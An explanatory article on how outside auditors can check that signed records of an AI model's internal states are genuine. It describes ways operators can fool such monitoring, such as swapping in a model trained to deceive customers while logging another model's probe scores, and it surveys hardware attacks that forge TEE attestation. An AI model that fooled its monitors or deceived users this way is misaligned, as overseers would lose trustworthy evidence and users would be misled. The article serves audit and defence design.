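# Verifying that signed records of an AI model's internal states match what it computed, when the operator controls the hardware

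## What a signature on a record proves, and what the verifier still has to establish

Most people who use a large AI model send text to a company's servers, where the model runs and produces an answer. Producing that answer takes a great deal of arithmetic, and researchers have learned to interpret some of it. From the numbers inside a model, they can sometimes tell what topic it is handling, or whether it represents a statement as false, even when they couldn't tell from the answer.

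An outsider who wants that kind of evidence (the *verifier*) has to rely on the company that owns and runs the machines (the *operator*), because only the operator can access the numbers. The operator can copy them while the model is in use, store them in a log, sign the log with a cryptographic key and hand it over. The verifier can then confirm that the signature is valid, but has only the operator's word for where the numbers came from.

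A signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. But an operator that wants to mislead the verifier can sign numbers from some other computation and the signature will still be valid, so the verifier has to establish separately that the numbers came from the computation they are supposed to record.

Auditors may have little evidence besides signed records, since the operator produces nearly all the evidence about what ran on its machines. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the Act's safety-framework rules. It is the first American state law to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026) in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act gives the auditor access to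 the developer's "materials", but the developer may impose security restrictions on that access.

### Internal states and measurements

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*, and the lists of numbers between the layers are the model's *internal states*, or activations. The pass produces a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step then picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Sampling will matter below because it happens outside the internal states.

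Internal states are large. A network with 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token after each layer produces 256 kilobytes per token, or about 260 megabytes for a thousand-token answer. So an operator will usually prefer to log *measurements*, which are values that a fixed function computes from the internal states. Two kinds are common.

A *linear probe* gives each token a score, $w \cdot h + b$, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal state $h$ at some layer, plus a constant $b$. Researchers collect internal states from two kinds of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high for one kind and low for the other.

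A *sparse autoencoder* is a smaller network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The entries in this list are called features, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a grammatical role. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on a model of 9 billion weights and keeps only the 32 strongest features at each token, which makes the log much smaller.

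### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 standard. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash, and changing one digit in a file changes its hash completely. Someone who has kept only the hash can therefore recognise the file later.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer applies the private key to the hash of a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If the check succeeds, someone who held the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature doesn't prove that the file's contents are true or when it was signed, since the signer can put false statements and any date in the file before signing it.

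### One record, from weights to signature

A *record* here means the logged internal states or measurements for one use of a model, together with the input, output and model they are said to belong to.

The operator first declares which model it serves. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a research design for auditing language-model services, the provider publishes a hash of the model's weights, which identifies the model without revealing the weights. The *reference weights* are the copy of the weights that a verifier uses to check a record. Next, a serving machine loads a file of weights into memory and runs a forward pass on the user's text. Code inside the serving software, often called a hook, copies the numbers at a chosen layer and computes the measurement. Another program writes the record. In Liu's format, every entry contains the features at one token and a header with the model's name, the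 autoencoder's release, the layer, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, a one-time number and the provider's public key. Finally, in the simple case considered here, a signing program hashes the record and signs it.

The signing program receives a block of bytes and has no access to the processor that did the arithmetic. The signature would still verify if the hook read the wrong layer, copied values from an earlier run, or took them from a random-number generator. The model's name in the header is a string that somebody typed into a configuration file. The hashes of input and output usefully tie the record to a particular conversation, but Liu says explicitly that this link does not prove that the features were computed on that conversation. Nothing in the chain connects the published hash of the weights to the file that the serving machine loaded.

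The signature covers only the last of four links: weights to forward pass, forward pass to captured values, captured values to stored record, and stored record to signature.

### Two models and a valid signature

Suppose the operator has told the verifier that it serves model A and has agreed to log a probe score for deception. It actually serves model B, a copy of A that it has trained further to persuade customers to buy the more expensive of two subscriptions. A user asks which plan to buy and receives B's answer, which recommends the more expensive one for unsound reasons. The probe would have given a score of, say, 0.91 on B's internal states.

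The operator now runs the finished conversation, both question and answer, through A. A did not write the answer and only processes it as text. The probe gives a score of 0.08. The operator then writes and signs a record with A's name, the hash of the question, the hash of the answer and this score.

The verifier finds nothing wrong with the record. The signature is valid, and the hashes match the copy of the conversation that the user can supply if asked. Suppose the verifier also has A's weights and performs a *rerun*, repeating the claimed computation to compare its internal states with the record. The rerun also gives 0.08, because that is what A computes from this text. Every entry in the record is correct, but the verifier is meant to infer from it that A was running when the user got advice, which is false.

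(There is a thread to pull here. The verifier can ask how likely A would have been to choose these words, and a sales pitch might look out of character. But that is a test of the text, and it gets weaker the more closely B resembles A. Rerun methods have to deal with this.)

Liu lists this example among the strategies open to a dishonest provider and calls it "parallel-commit". The provider serves users from a substitute model, runs the advertised model alongside, and records the advertised model's features. Liu's detection results concern other frauds, in which the provider records the substitute's own features, trains the substitute to imitate the advertised model, or makes the features up. The defence against parallel-commit is that it saves little money, because the provider still has to run the advertised model. In Liu's test the fraud took 0.97 times as long as honest service, so a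 provider who swapped models to save money would save about 3 per cent. Liu adds that this figure comes from a single serving setup and leaves out savings from parallel hardware and shared caches, so the true saving could be larger.

Even if the argument is right, it only covers providers who cheat to save on computing. An operator that serves B because B sells more subscriptions, or because B does something the verifier would object to, will accept the extra computation of running A as well. *IMMACULATE* has a similar limit, since it finds that honest logging is the best strategy for a server whose incentive is to reduce costs. That may be enough for customers who worry about paying for an expensive model and getting a cheap one, but a safety audit has to consider other motives.

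*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with attackers who smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its answers, describes a variant that is even harder to detect from the records. The attacker logs the text the model would have written but sends the recipient something else. Because the recorded internal states match the logged text, the records contain no sign of the substitution. A verifier could detect it only with a copy of what the recipient received.

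### Five claims

It helps to split "these records are genuine" into five separate claims. They run roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

1. The record has not changed since someone signed it.
2. The declared model, given this text, yields these internal states.
3. That model produced the output that the user received.
4. The machine ran that model, and not another with the same output.
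5. No relevant computation is missing from the records.

In the subscription example claims 1 and 2 are true and claim 3 is false.

A signature by itself supports only **Claim 1**. If the operator holds the key, it can edit a record later, sign the new version and delete the old one, and the new signature will verify. Claim 1 therefore protects the verifier against outsiders and accidents, but hardly at all against the operator, unless the operator has already given away a hash that fixes the content (a commitment).

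Papers in this field do not always separate claim 1 from the claims that follow it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe AFTUNE, a system in which a provider stores the internal states at the borders between groups of layers and sends their hashes to the client, possibly signed with the provider's own key. They distinguish "stored data integrity" from "computational correctness", which is close to the distinction between claims 1 and 2. But they define the first as whether stored data "faithfully reflect what was produced", and they check it by matching hashes. Matching hashes can only show that the stored data are the data that somebody hashed, and the hashes would still match if the provider had hashed the wrong numbers from the start. AFTUNE combines the hash check with a later re-execution, which has to establish that the stored data reflect what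 was produced.

**Claim 2** concerns the internal states that a network with given weights produces from a given text, regardless of what any machine actually ran. It is the easiest of the five claims for a verifier to test, because the test can run on other hardware at another time, provided somebody supplies the reference weights. If the operator in the example had signed B's internal states under A's name, a rerun would have exposed the fraud unless B's states were very close to A's. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers both a server that returns values from a different model and one that manipulates the internal values directly, and notes that the input stays fixed because the client knows it. Made-up values would have to start from the true input, end at the desired false output, and appear consistent with the real model's weights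 in between.

Two honest runs rarely agree to the last digit, because rounding and the order of additions differ between machines. Liu compared honest runs across number formats, low-level processor code and text positions, and found that the features differed by 2.1 per cent at the median and 6.5 per cent at the 95th percentile. The claim "yields these internal states" should therefore read "yields these internal states within a tolerance", and an operator could use that tolerance to hide something.

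**Claim 3** adds the link between the model and the output the user received. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking model outputs despite such numerical differences, explains why no comparison of internal states can establish that link. A provider can take any text, written by another model or by a person, run the declared model over it, log the resulting states and pass every comparison with a perfect score. The comparison shows that some forward pass leads from this text to these states. It cannot show whether the model chose the text, because sampling leaves no trace in the states. *DiFR* calls what the comparison shows "reconstructability", as opposed to "generation authenticity". To support claim 3, a verifier also needs evidence that the declared model, under the declared sampling settings, would have written this output, and evidence that this is the output the user received.

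**Claim 4**, that the machine ran A, follows logically from claim 3, that A produced the output. It still needs its own check because outside tests of claim 3 compare outputs, and two different computations can have the same output. For example, many different models could answer "No" to the same question.

A toy system by Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, shows the gap with small numbers. Belay trained networks on an arithmetic task with four inputs $a, b, c, d$ between 0 and 15. The network has to pass through two intermediate values on the way to its answer $y$:

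$$z_2 = (a+b+c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8.$$

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), the network computes $z_2 = 4$, then $z_3 = 5$, and outputs 5. Belay then runs the same input again but replaces $z_2$ with 12. Now $z_3$ is 13, but the output is still 5, because 13 and 5 leave the same remainder when divided by 8. A verifier who knows the input and output and reruns the network will get $z_2 = 4$. If the operator's record also lists $z_2$ as 4, it will match both the rerun and the output, even though the machine may have used 12.

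Claim 3 is not enough for the verifier, who asked for internal states because different internal states can produce the same answer, though this gap doesn't matter to someone who cares only about answers.

**Claim 5** is that the collection of records is *complete*, whereas the first four claims concern one record at a time. An operator could serve the public from A and keep accurate records of that, while running B on a separate rack for selected customers with logging switched off. Every record in the archive would satisfy claims 1 to 4, and checking signatures would not reveal the missing records, so evidence for claim 5 has to come from outside the records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* bases its whole detection scheme on the assumption that all messages are logged, and states that an attacker who can send unlogged outputs will escape detection.

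### What the operator controls

How much of this a verifier should worry about depends on what the operator can do, which in this setting is a lot. Jin and colleagues assume an adversary who may control all software and infrastructure outside a secure part of the processor, and who fully understands the system of checks. This seems about right for an operator that owns its machines, and five of its powers matter most.

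- **The weights.** The operator decides which file the serving machine loads. It can load another one for an hour, or for one customer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, recommend regular checks that served models match reference hashes, ideally over a channel that the hardware enforces. The word "ideally" is doing a lot of work there. If the operator's own software computes the hash and reports it, the verifier is back to taking the operator's word.
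- **The software.** This covers the program that routes each request to a model, the hook, the code that computes the measurement, and the logger. It also covers text that the user never sees. Banerjee and Aarne mention a swapped system prompt (the instructions an operator places ahead of the user's message) as a relative of the weight swap. With a hidden prompt the weights can be exactly as declared and the internal states still differ from those that the recorded text would give.
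- **The keys.** An operator that holds the signing key can sign anything, as often as it likes.
- **Physical access.** The machines stand in the operator's building. This is the power that secure processors are meant to blunt.
- **The choice of what to log.** Somebody picks the layers, the measurements, the sessions and the machines that fall under the scheme. If the operator picks, it can leave out whatever would look bad, and no individual record will be false.

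An operator can sign false records in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne focus mostly on intruders and disloyal employees who tamper with a model without the company's knowledge. The company would then believe the false records it signed, and a verifier who relied on its honesty would be misled too.

The operator cannot change a user's saved copy of a conversation, or what a given set of weights produces on a given text. It also cannot predict which records a verifier will pick at random, which may deter an operator with something to lose if caught. Most proposed methods rely on one of these limits.

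### The same problem in arms control

Treaty inspectors faced this difficulty long before anyone wanted to audit a language model. A state that has agreed to limit its weapons (the *host*) lets another party (the *monitor*) collect data on whether it complies. The host has a motive to falsify the data, and the monitor might forge data to accuse the host.

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a United States weapons laboratory. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) writes that after nearly two decades of development "a complete technical solution is in hand". The solution chains together two or more private authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. The parties cannot forge data undetectably unless all of them collude. No data need to be kept secret from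 anyone, and an outside arbiter can be convinced that the data are authentic.

Simmons's solution is complete under its assumptions. Simmons assumes that a data acquisition system both sides can use already exists, and that deception is possible only by forging, modifying or retransmitting the data. Within those limits, the solution does more than an ordinary signature, because it protects both sides and also satisfies third parties. A later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key methods for treaties with many members and authentication of data at all critical monitoring stations. All of this secures claim 1 above. Simmons also assumes that the sensor worked and was pointed at the right thing.

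Later work on arms control addresses the part that Simmons set aside. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) uses "authentication" to mean the process by which an inspector gains confidence that the verification system works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. Simmons applies the word to the data rather than the instrument. The paper notes that the weapon's owner has a strong incentive to cheat the measurement and keep the weapon.

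Marleau (2015), *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a set of Sandia slides for a meeting in Beijing, says that a weapons inspector wants confidence that a relevant measurement took place and that the result represents the truth. A verifier of signed AI records needs almost the same assurance. Marleau's example is a proposed test for nuclear warheads. The host loads a set of detectors in advance with the inverse of the image that a genuine warhead would give, so that a genuine warhead produces a blank result and the inspector learns nothing secret about its design. But the host owns the preloaded pattern, the measurement and the result, so Marleau asks how the inspector can know that a relevant measurement took place. As a partial remedy, Marleau suggests letting the inspector choose which detector goes with which object. Marleau also asks how anyone can trust digital code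 and computers, given malicious firmware, and leans towards simple, passive, analogue instruments.

An AI verifier cannot follow that last preference, since the object under inspection is itself a digital computation. But a verifier with the reference weights and the text can repeat a forward pass, whereas a treaty inspector cannot repeat an underground explosion to check the seismograph's reading. The AI verifier is therefore better off than the treaty inspector on claim 2, but in much the same position on claims 3 to 5, which concern what happened on a certain machine at a certain time.

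### Current practice, and the question of meaning

No AI developer appears to supply outside verifiers with signed records of its models' internal states, though a private arrangement or a page in a developer's documentation could easily have gone unnoticed.

The closest thing in the research literature is probably Belay's toy system. Instrumentation in the network records $z_2$ and $z_3$ at the moment the network uses them and writes each into a "receipt" with a keyed hash. Unlike a signature, a keyed hash is made and checked with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Belay then lets the verified value of $z_2$ slightly influence the choice of words in a short generated report, so that a detector can recover the value from the text alone. In the final tests this worked for all 128 matched pairs of runs, both in a network with 12,648 weights and in a transformer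 (the type of network behind today's language models) with 546,088. Belay assumes that the instrumentation, the verifier and the keys are all sound, roughly as Simmons did in 1988. Such receipts let a verifier distinguish the run through 4 from the run through 12 only if the verifier already trusts the device that writes them.

Even if all five claims hold, the verifier knows only which numbers the model computed, and still has to work out what they mean. Belay's work also illustrates this difficulty. Belay trained three further transformers on the answers alone, with no supervision on $z_2$ or $z_3$, and all three learned the task perfectly. Linear probes on the one set aside for development found no intermediate state that met the test's criteria. The network may never have formed $z_2$, because the answer depends only on the remainder of $5(a+b+c)+d$ on division by 8, which a network can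 compute without working out $z_2$ in full. Or it may have formed $z_2$ in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. An authentic record of the probe results would be consistent with both explanations.

The same doubt applies to the deception probe in the subscription example. A low score may mean that the model was honest with the user, or that it deceived the user in a way unlike any of the examples researchers used to fit the probe. Which of these is true is a question for interpretability research, separate from whether the record is genuine.

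## Choosing what captures and signs the measurements

Signed records, including Belay's receipts, are only as trustworthy as the device that writes them. A verifier therefore has to decide early where the capturing code will run and where the signing key will be stored. The options are ordinary software on the operator's machine, a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) inside that machine, and a separate device that the verifier supplies or inspects.

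### Ordinary software

The hook described earlier is ordinary software. It costs little and runs on any server, but it leaves the operator with all the powers listed above.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant box that signs what it receives and never releases the key. Moving the key into one would stop a thief from copying it, but does little against the operator, who can send the box a made-up probe score and get back a valid signature.

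### Attestation, step by step

A TEE is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs in it. Intel's current version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so an operator can move its existing serving software inside without rewriting it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and shuts out the hypervisor, the program the operator uses to run virtual machines.

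A verifier somewhere else needs evidence that this protection is on and that the right program is behind it. *Attestation* is a statement about the running code, signed by a key inside the hardware. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The operator's software creates the virtual machine, and trusted firmware in the processor hashes the code and settings that go into it. The technical literature calls this hash a "measurement". Here it will be the *launch hash*, to keep it apart from probe scores and the like.
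2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay a report from a day when the machine ran honest code.
3. The program inside the virtual machine requests a report. The report contains the launch hash and a short field that the program fills itself, for instance with the random number. On TDX the processor authenticates the report with a keyed hash, and a special Intel program then turns it into a signed *quote* that outsiders can check.
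4. A certificate, signed with a key higher up, accompanies the key that signed the quote. The chain of certificates ends at a root key belonging to the chip maker.
5. The verifier checks the quote. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three tests: the signature must lead back to the chip maker, the launch hash must match an approved reference, and the random number must be fresh.

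If all three tests succeed, the verifier has evidence that an approved program started in a genuine TEE. This isn't yet evidence about any particular computation, because attestation certifies the installed software and "offers no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes" (*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, 2026).

The usual way to close this gap is to restrict what the approved program will sign. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, point out that if a program inside a TEE produces quotes only for specific computations, a verifier who knows how the program behaves can infer from a quote that the computation took place. They propose "inference cards", signed statements that tie one output to one model and one input. A card could also show that an explanation of the output came from the same run. A probe score is similar to such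 an explanation, so *Laminator* comes close to a design for authentic records of internal states. However, its implementation ran only small models, on an older Intel TEE that cannot run large language models efficiently.

### Why the GPU's attestation depends on the CPU's

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so their internal states arise outside the central processor (CPU) that the steps above protect. NVIDIA's H100 and its later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU can sign its own report of its configuration, such as its firmware and whether the mode is on. The report does not cover the program that sends work to the GPU, because that program runs on the CPU.

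For this reason, NVIDIA's confidential mode "cannot operate independently", according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The operator has to pair the GPU with a CPU that has a TEE, and *C8s* (2026) calls the CPU the "trust anchor" of the pair. The program in the CPU's protected virtual machine obtains the GPU's report and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the two reports. Its program hashes the inputs, runs the model on the GPU, hashes the outputs, and puts these hashes and the GPU's report into the field that the CPU signs. The verifier then has a single quote covering both processors. On Intel TDX with an H100, this added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations, so slowdown is not the main obstacle.

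How well a GPU protects the internal states depends on its generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts its traffic with the CPU but leaves its own memory and the direct links between H100s unprotected. *C8s* disagrees about the memory, describing the confidential mode as encrypting GPU memory without making an exception for the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs as protecting activations both in memory and on the links between GPUs. Protecting the links matters for models too large for one GPU, because their internal states have to travel over them.

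### What the attested program has to do

The launch hash covers the program but usually not the weights, which the program loads later from a much larger file. If the approved program loads any file without checking it, the operator can have a valid attestation and still serve a different model.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the hash together with a random number. To avoid requesting a slow hardware quote for every answer, the system makes a signing key inside the TEE, attests that key once, and signs everything afterwards with it. If one combines this with the hashes in *PAL\*M* and applies both to internal states, the signature on a record would look something like this:

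$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(H(W),\; H(f),\; H(x),\; H(y),\; f(h),\; n\big)$$

Here $k$ is the private key made inside the TEE, $H$ is a hash function, $W$ is the weights, $f$ is the measuring function, $x$ is the full input, $y$ is the output, $h$ is the internal states and $n$ is a fresh number. Nobody appears to have built exactly this for probe scores.

- **The weights, $W$.** The program has to hash the copy in protected memory and then use that same copy. If it hashes a file on disk and reads the file again later, the operator can exchange the file in between.
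- **The measuring function, $f$.** A probe is itself a set of numbers in a file. An operator who replaces the probe's weights $w$ with zeros gets the score $b$ for every conversation, whatever the model does. The hash must therefore cover these numbers and the choice of layer.
- **The code that reads $h$.** The hook has to run inside the protected virtual machine. If an ordinary program outside delivers the internal states, the TEE signs whatever arrives.
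- **The input, $x$.** This has to include any hidden system prompt. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides on *Laminator* and *PAL\*M*, shows a chat attestation that hashes the conversation's history separately from the latest question.

The output $y$ needs more care. If the approved program accepts a finished conversation and returns a probe score, the operator can repeat the subscription fraud with A running inside the TEE and get a record with a valid attestation and the same score of 0.08.

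So the approved program has to write the answer itself, including the sampling, and sign scores only for answers it wrote. The TEE's record will then contain the hash of A's own answer, which won't match the sales pitch the user received, but someone still has to compare the hash with the user's copy.

This comparison is still needed when an encrypted connection runs from the user straight into the TEE, because such connections can be diverted and the saved copy of the conversation is the more dependable link. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that a client can verify a legitimate server and still end up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none of them prevented this.

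A program that meets all these conditions gives the verifier good evidence for claims 2 and 4, and for claim 3 where a user's copy is available. It would also distinguish Belay's run through 4 from the run through 12, because the hook reads the value the machine used. It gives no evidence for claim 5, since the operator can run B on machines without a TEE.

### Four assumptions

That good evidence depends on four assumptions about things the verifier mostly cannot see.

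The verifier has to trust the chip maker, because the chip maker could certify a key that doesn't belong to a protected processor. *Laminator* lists the chip maker as a root of trust.

The approved program and the firmware beneath it must do what the verifier thinks they do. A launch hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so the verifier needs the source code and a way to reproduce the exact program from it. These can be hard to get. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual (a company that builds on TEEs), notes that Google publishes the start-up firmware of its protected virtual machines only in compiled form, without the source, so outsiders cannot reproduce the build.

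The attestation key must never leave the hardware, and the hardware must not be physically attacked. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as devices on the memory bus and swapped GPUs, from their analysis. They checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but the result holds only if no physical attacks occur.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025 several groups of researchers showed that the last two assumptions fail more cheaply than most people had supposed.

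In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had Intel's "UpToDate" status, its mark of full trust. They had physical access to the machines and used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. With such a key, they could sign any report they liked for software running with no protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine. This is less serious than obtaining AMD's own attestation key, but it is still a serious problem for a design that keeps the program's record-signing key inside the virtual machine.

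The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the workload outside any protection, using an attestation from a different computer. This did not require the GPU itself to fail because the GPU's attestation uses protected virtual machines on the CPU as its trust anchor, according to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

Two related attacks on servers with an older type of memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap extracted an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes, again for less than $1,000, according to the Ritual engineer's essay. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that a rogue cloud provider could use it to compromise attestation and put backdoors into protected workloads.

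The chip makers did not dispute the findings. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption of existing processors.

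A year later the hardware problem is still open. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September, describes a device with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes and then control entirely by software. With it, the owner of an Intel server can start a virtual machine containing any backdoor and have its attestation report show the launch hash of an approved program. This forgery also works in Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that two of the team's other attacks, reading a victim's memory and switching the victim to debug mode, worked only in the default mode. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is feasible and that Intel and AMD again place the attack outside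 their threat models.

Chip makers do accept responsibility for fixing attacks that use only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It forged AMD attestation reports and worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates, and a verifier can refuse reports from machines that lack them. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on the same AMD technology that also forges valid reports. A verifier who relies on AMD's attestation therefore has to keep track of new flaws, and before a flaw became public, the operator may have used it to sign false records.

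### When the operator is the suspect

Intel and AMD have a defensible reason for leaving physical attacks out of scope. They sell server processors for data centres, which have guards. If a hospital rents a server and fears hackers, those guards help protect its data, so a $159 device that somebody has to carry past them is a modest worry.

A verifier who suspects the operator can't rely on the guards to protect the hardware, because they work for the operator. The operator's technicians can open a server whenever they like, take as long as they need and try again if they break something. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

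An attestation key taken from one machine can also sign forged reports for any other. An operator could buy a single server and attack it without touching the racks that the verifier knows about, so locks and cameras around those racks would not help. The verifier can counter this by accepting quotes only from a fixed list of processors in places it considers secure. Chuang and colleagues mention such lists, along with proofs of location, among the measures that users of TEEs have begun to adopt.

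An ordinary Intel quote does not show who physically controls the hardware, which the Ritual engineer calls "custody". The engineer claims to be able to start Google's published firmware in "my basement lab" and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's cloud adds its own certificate showing that the virtual machine runs there. Intel has also published a specification, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets an owner sign for particular processors, though the tools for it had not shipped when the engineer wrote. Such an endorsement helps a verifier when the owner is a third party, but a suspect who owns the machine would only be confirming that ownership.

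### A separate device

A device that the verifier built and the operator has never opened avoids most of these problems, but getting internal states into it is difficult. They arise inside a GPU and mostly stay there, so the device receives only what the operator's software sends. It would add a trustworthy time stamp and keep the signing key from the operator, but the operator could still invent the values.

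Without the operator's cooperation, a device on a network cable can copy a model's inputs and outputs. When the model is spread over several GPUs, some internal states also cross the links between them, and a device there might copy those. On Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, however, the traffic on these links is encrypted so that the operator can't read it. The verifier's device couldn't read it either unless the attested program gave it a key. A verifier may therefore have to choose between copying traffic with a device and relying on an attested program in confidential mode, or design the two together from the start.

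The operator and the verifier will also disagree about who should make the device, because the operator won't want a foreign device with access to its customers' conversations and the verifier won't want one that the operator supplies. Weapons inspections raise the same problem. A host state does not want an inspector to take home an instrument that has been used to examine the inside of a warhead, so it may insist on supplying or keeping the equipment. Inspectors have three main ways of gaining confidence in equipment that has been in the host's possession.

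The inspector can choose units at random. Suppose the host delivers ten identical units, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has rigged two or more, at least one rigged unit will be among the nine. If it has rigged exactly one, that unit has a 1 in 10 chance of going into service undetected. In general, the host's chance of success with $n$ units is at most $1/n$. Marleau's suggestion that the inspector choose which detector goes with which object has a similar purpose.

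The calculation assumes that dismantling a unit reveals any tampering, which is plausible for a simple radiation detector but doubtful for a processor with billions of transistors. Dismantling units also gives no protection against a flaw the host has put into every unit's design, because the inspector then has no clean unit for comparison.

Seals are tags or enclosures that show whether somebody has opened a case. They are a fairly good defence against the physical attacks on TEEs, because those attacks require access to the server's memory. But De Meulemeester and colleagues need only one brief visit for their attack, and they list tampering during delivery as one way to carry it out, so the seal has to be in place before the operator is first alone with the machine. Servers also need repairs, and each repair breaks the seal and requires another visit from the inspector. That is manageable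 for a few dozen machines but probably not for an entire data centre. Seals on the verifier's own racks don't protect against a key taken from a machine elsewhere, so the verifier also needs the list of accepted processors.

In joint testing, both sides try the equipment on known objects before they rely on it. For AI records, they could run a small public model, compute its internal states independently and compare them with what the device reports. Differential fuzz testing, which the 2024 paper on sensor tampering discusses, extends this idea by feeding the same unusual inputs to two systems and checking whether their responses differ. These tests are good at finding faults but weaker against sabotage, because a rigged device can behave correctly until it receives a particular input that only the host knows.

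Simmons's principle that each party should have to trust only the part it contributed also applies here. The device could contain two signing modules, one from each party, so that neither could forge a record alone, but the modules would still sign whatever numbers reached them, even if they were wrong.

All of these methods work best on simple equipment, which is a reason to use a separate device with a small job, such as hashing data and recording when it arrived, rather than one meant to follow everything a GPU computes.

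### How much trust in chips is enough

People who work on TEEs disagree about what attestation still guarantees after these attacks, and the answer seems to depend on who is auditing whom.

There is a decent case that attestation on guarded premises is enough for commercial audits. A developer that rents servers from a large cloud company, for example, would have to get past the company's guards or bribe its staff to forge an attestation quote by physically attacking those servers. The Ritual engineer argues that a hardware attack inside such a data centre needs a chain of people who know about it. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that a cloud company would not steal from its customers because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

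*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running agreed audit code on agreed test data against the model inside a TEE, which releases only a single aggregated result, so the developer doesn't have to show its weights to the auditor. However, the TEE may hold only a compressed version of the model while the developer deploys the full one. The two may give similar test results, but their internal states differ, so a record of the compressed model's states doesn't match what the deployed model computed.

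A reader of the Ritual engineer's essay asked whether the engineer was saying that TEEs don't work and everyone should trust the cloud companies. The engineer replied that a cloud company's endorsement currently provides the missing assurance about physical custody. Attestation on guarded premises replaces trust in the developer with trust in whoever controls the premises. This helps if that is a different company with little to gain from fraud, but much less if the operator owns the building. The operator would then have to give an outside party custody of some machines, or accept a list of approved processors together with seals and site visits.

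Customers may not be able to buy even the basic version. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for running models, offers inference inside a TEE through its API. Both companies sell the underlying technology for other purposes.

The argument for guarded premises fails between rival states, because a government can compel everyone involved. The Ritual engineer notes that American authorities can demand data from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer. The engineer also thinks that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root keys of the processors they sell, so a government could demand those too, but concedes that this is speculative. If the engineer is right, a state inspecting a data centre in the chip maker's home country would receive quotes that the country's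 government could have forged.

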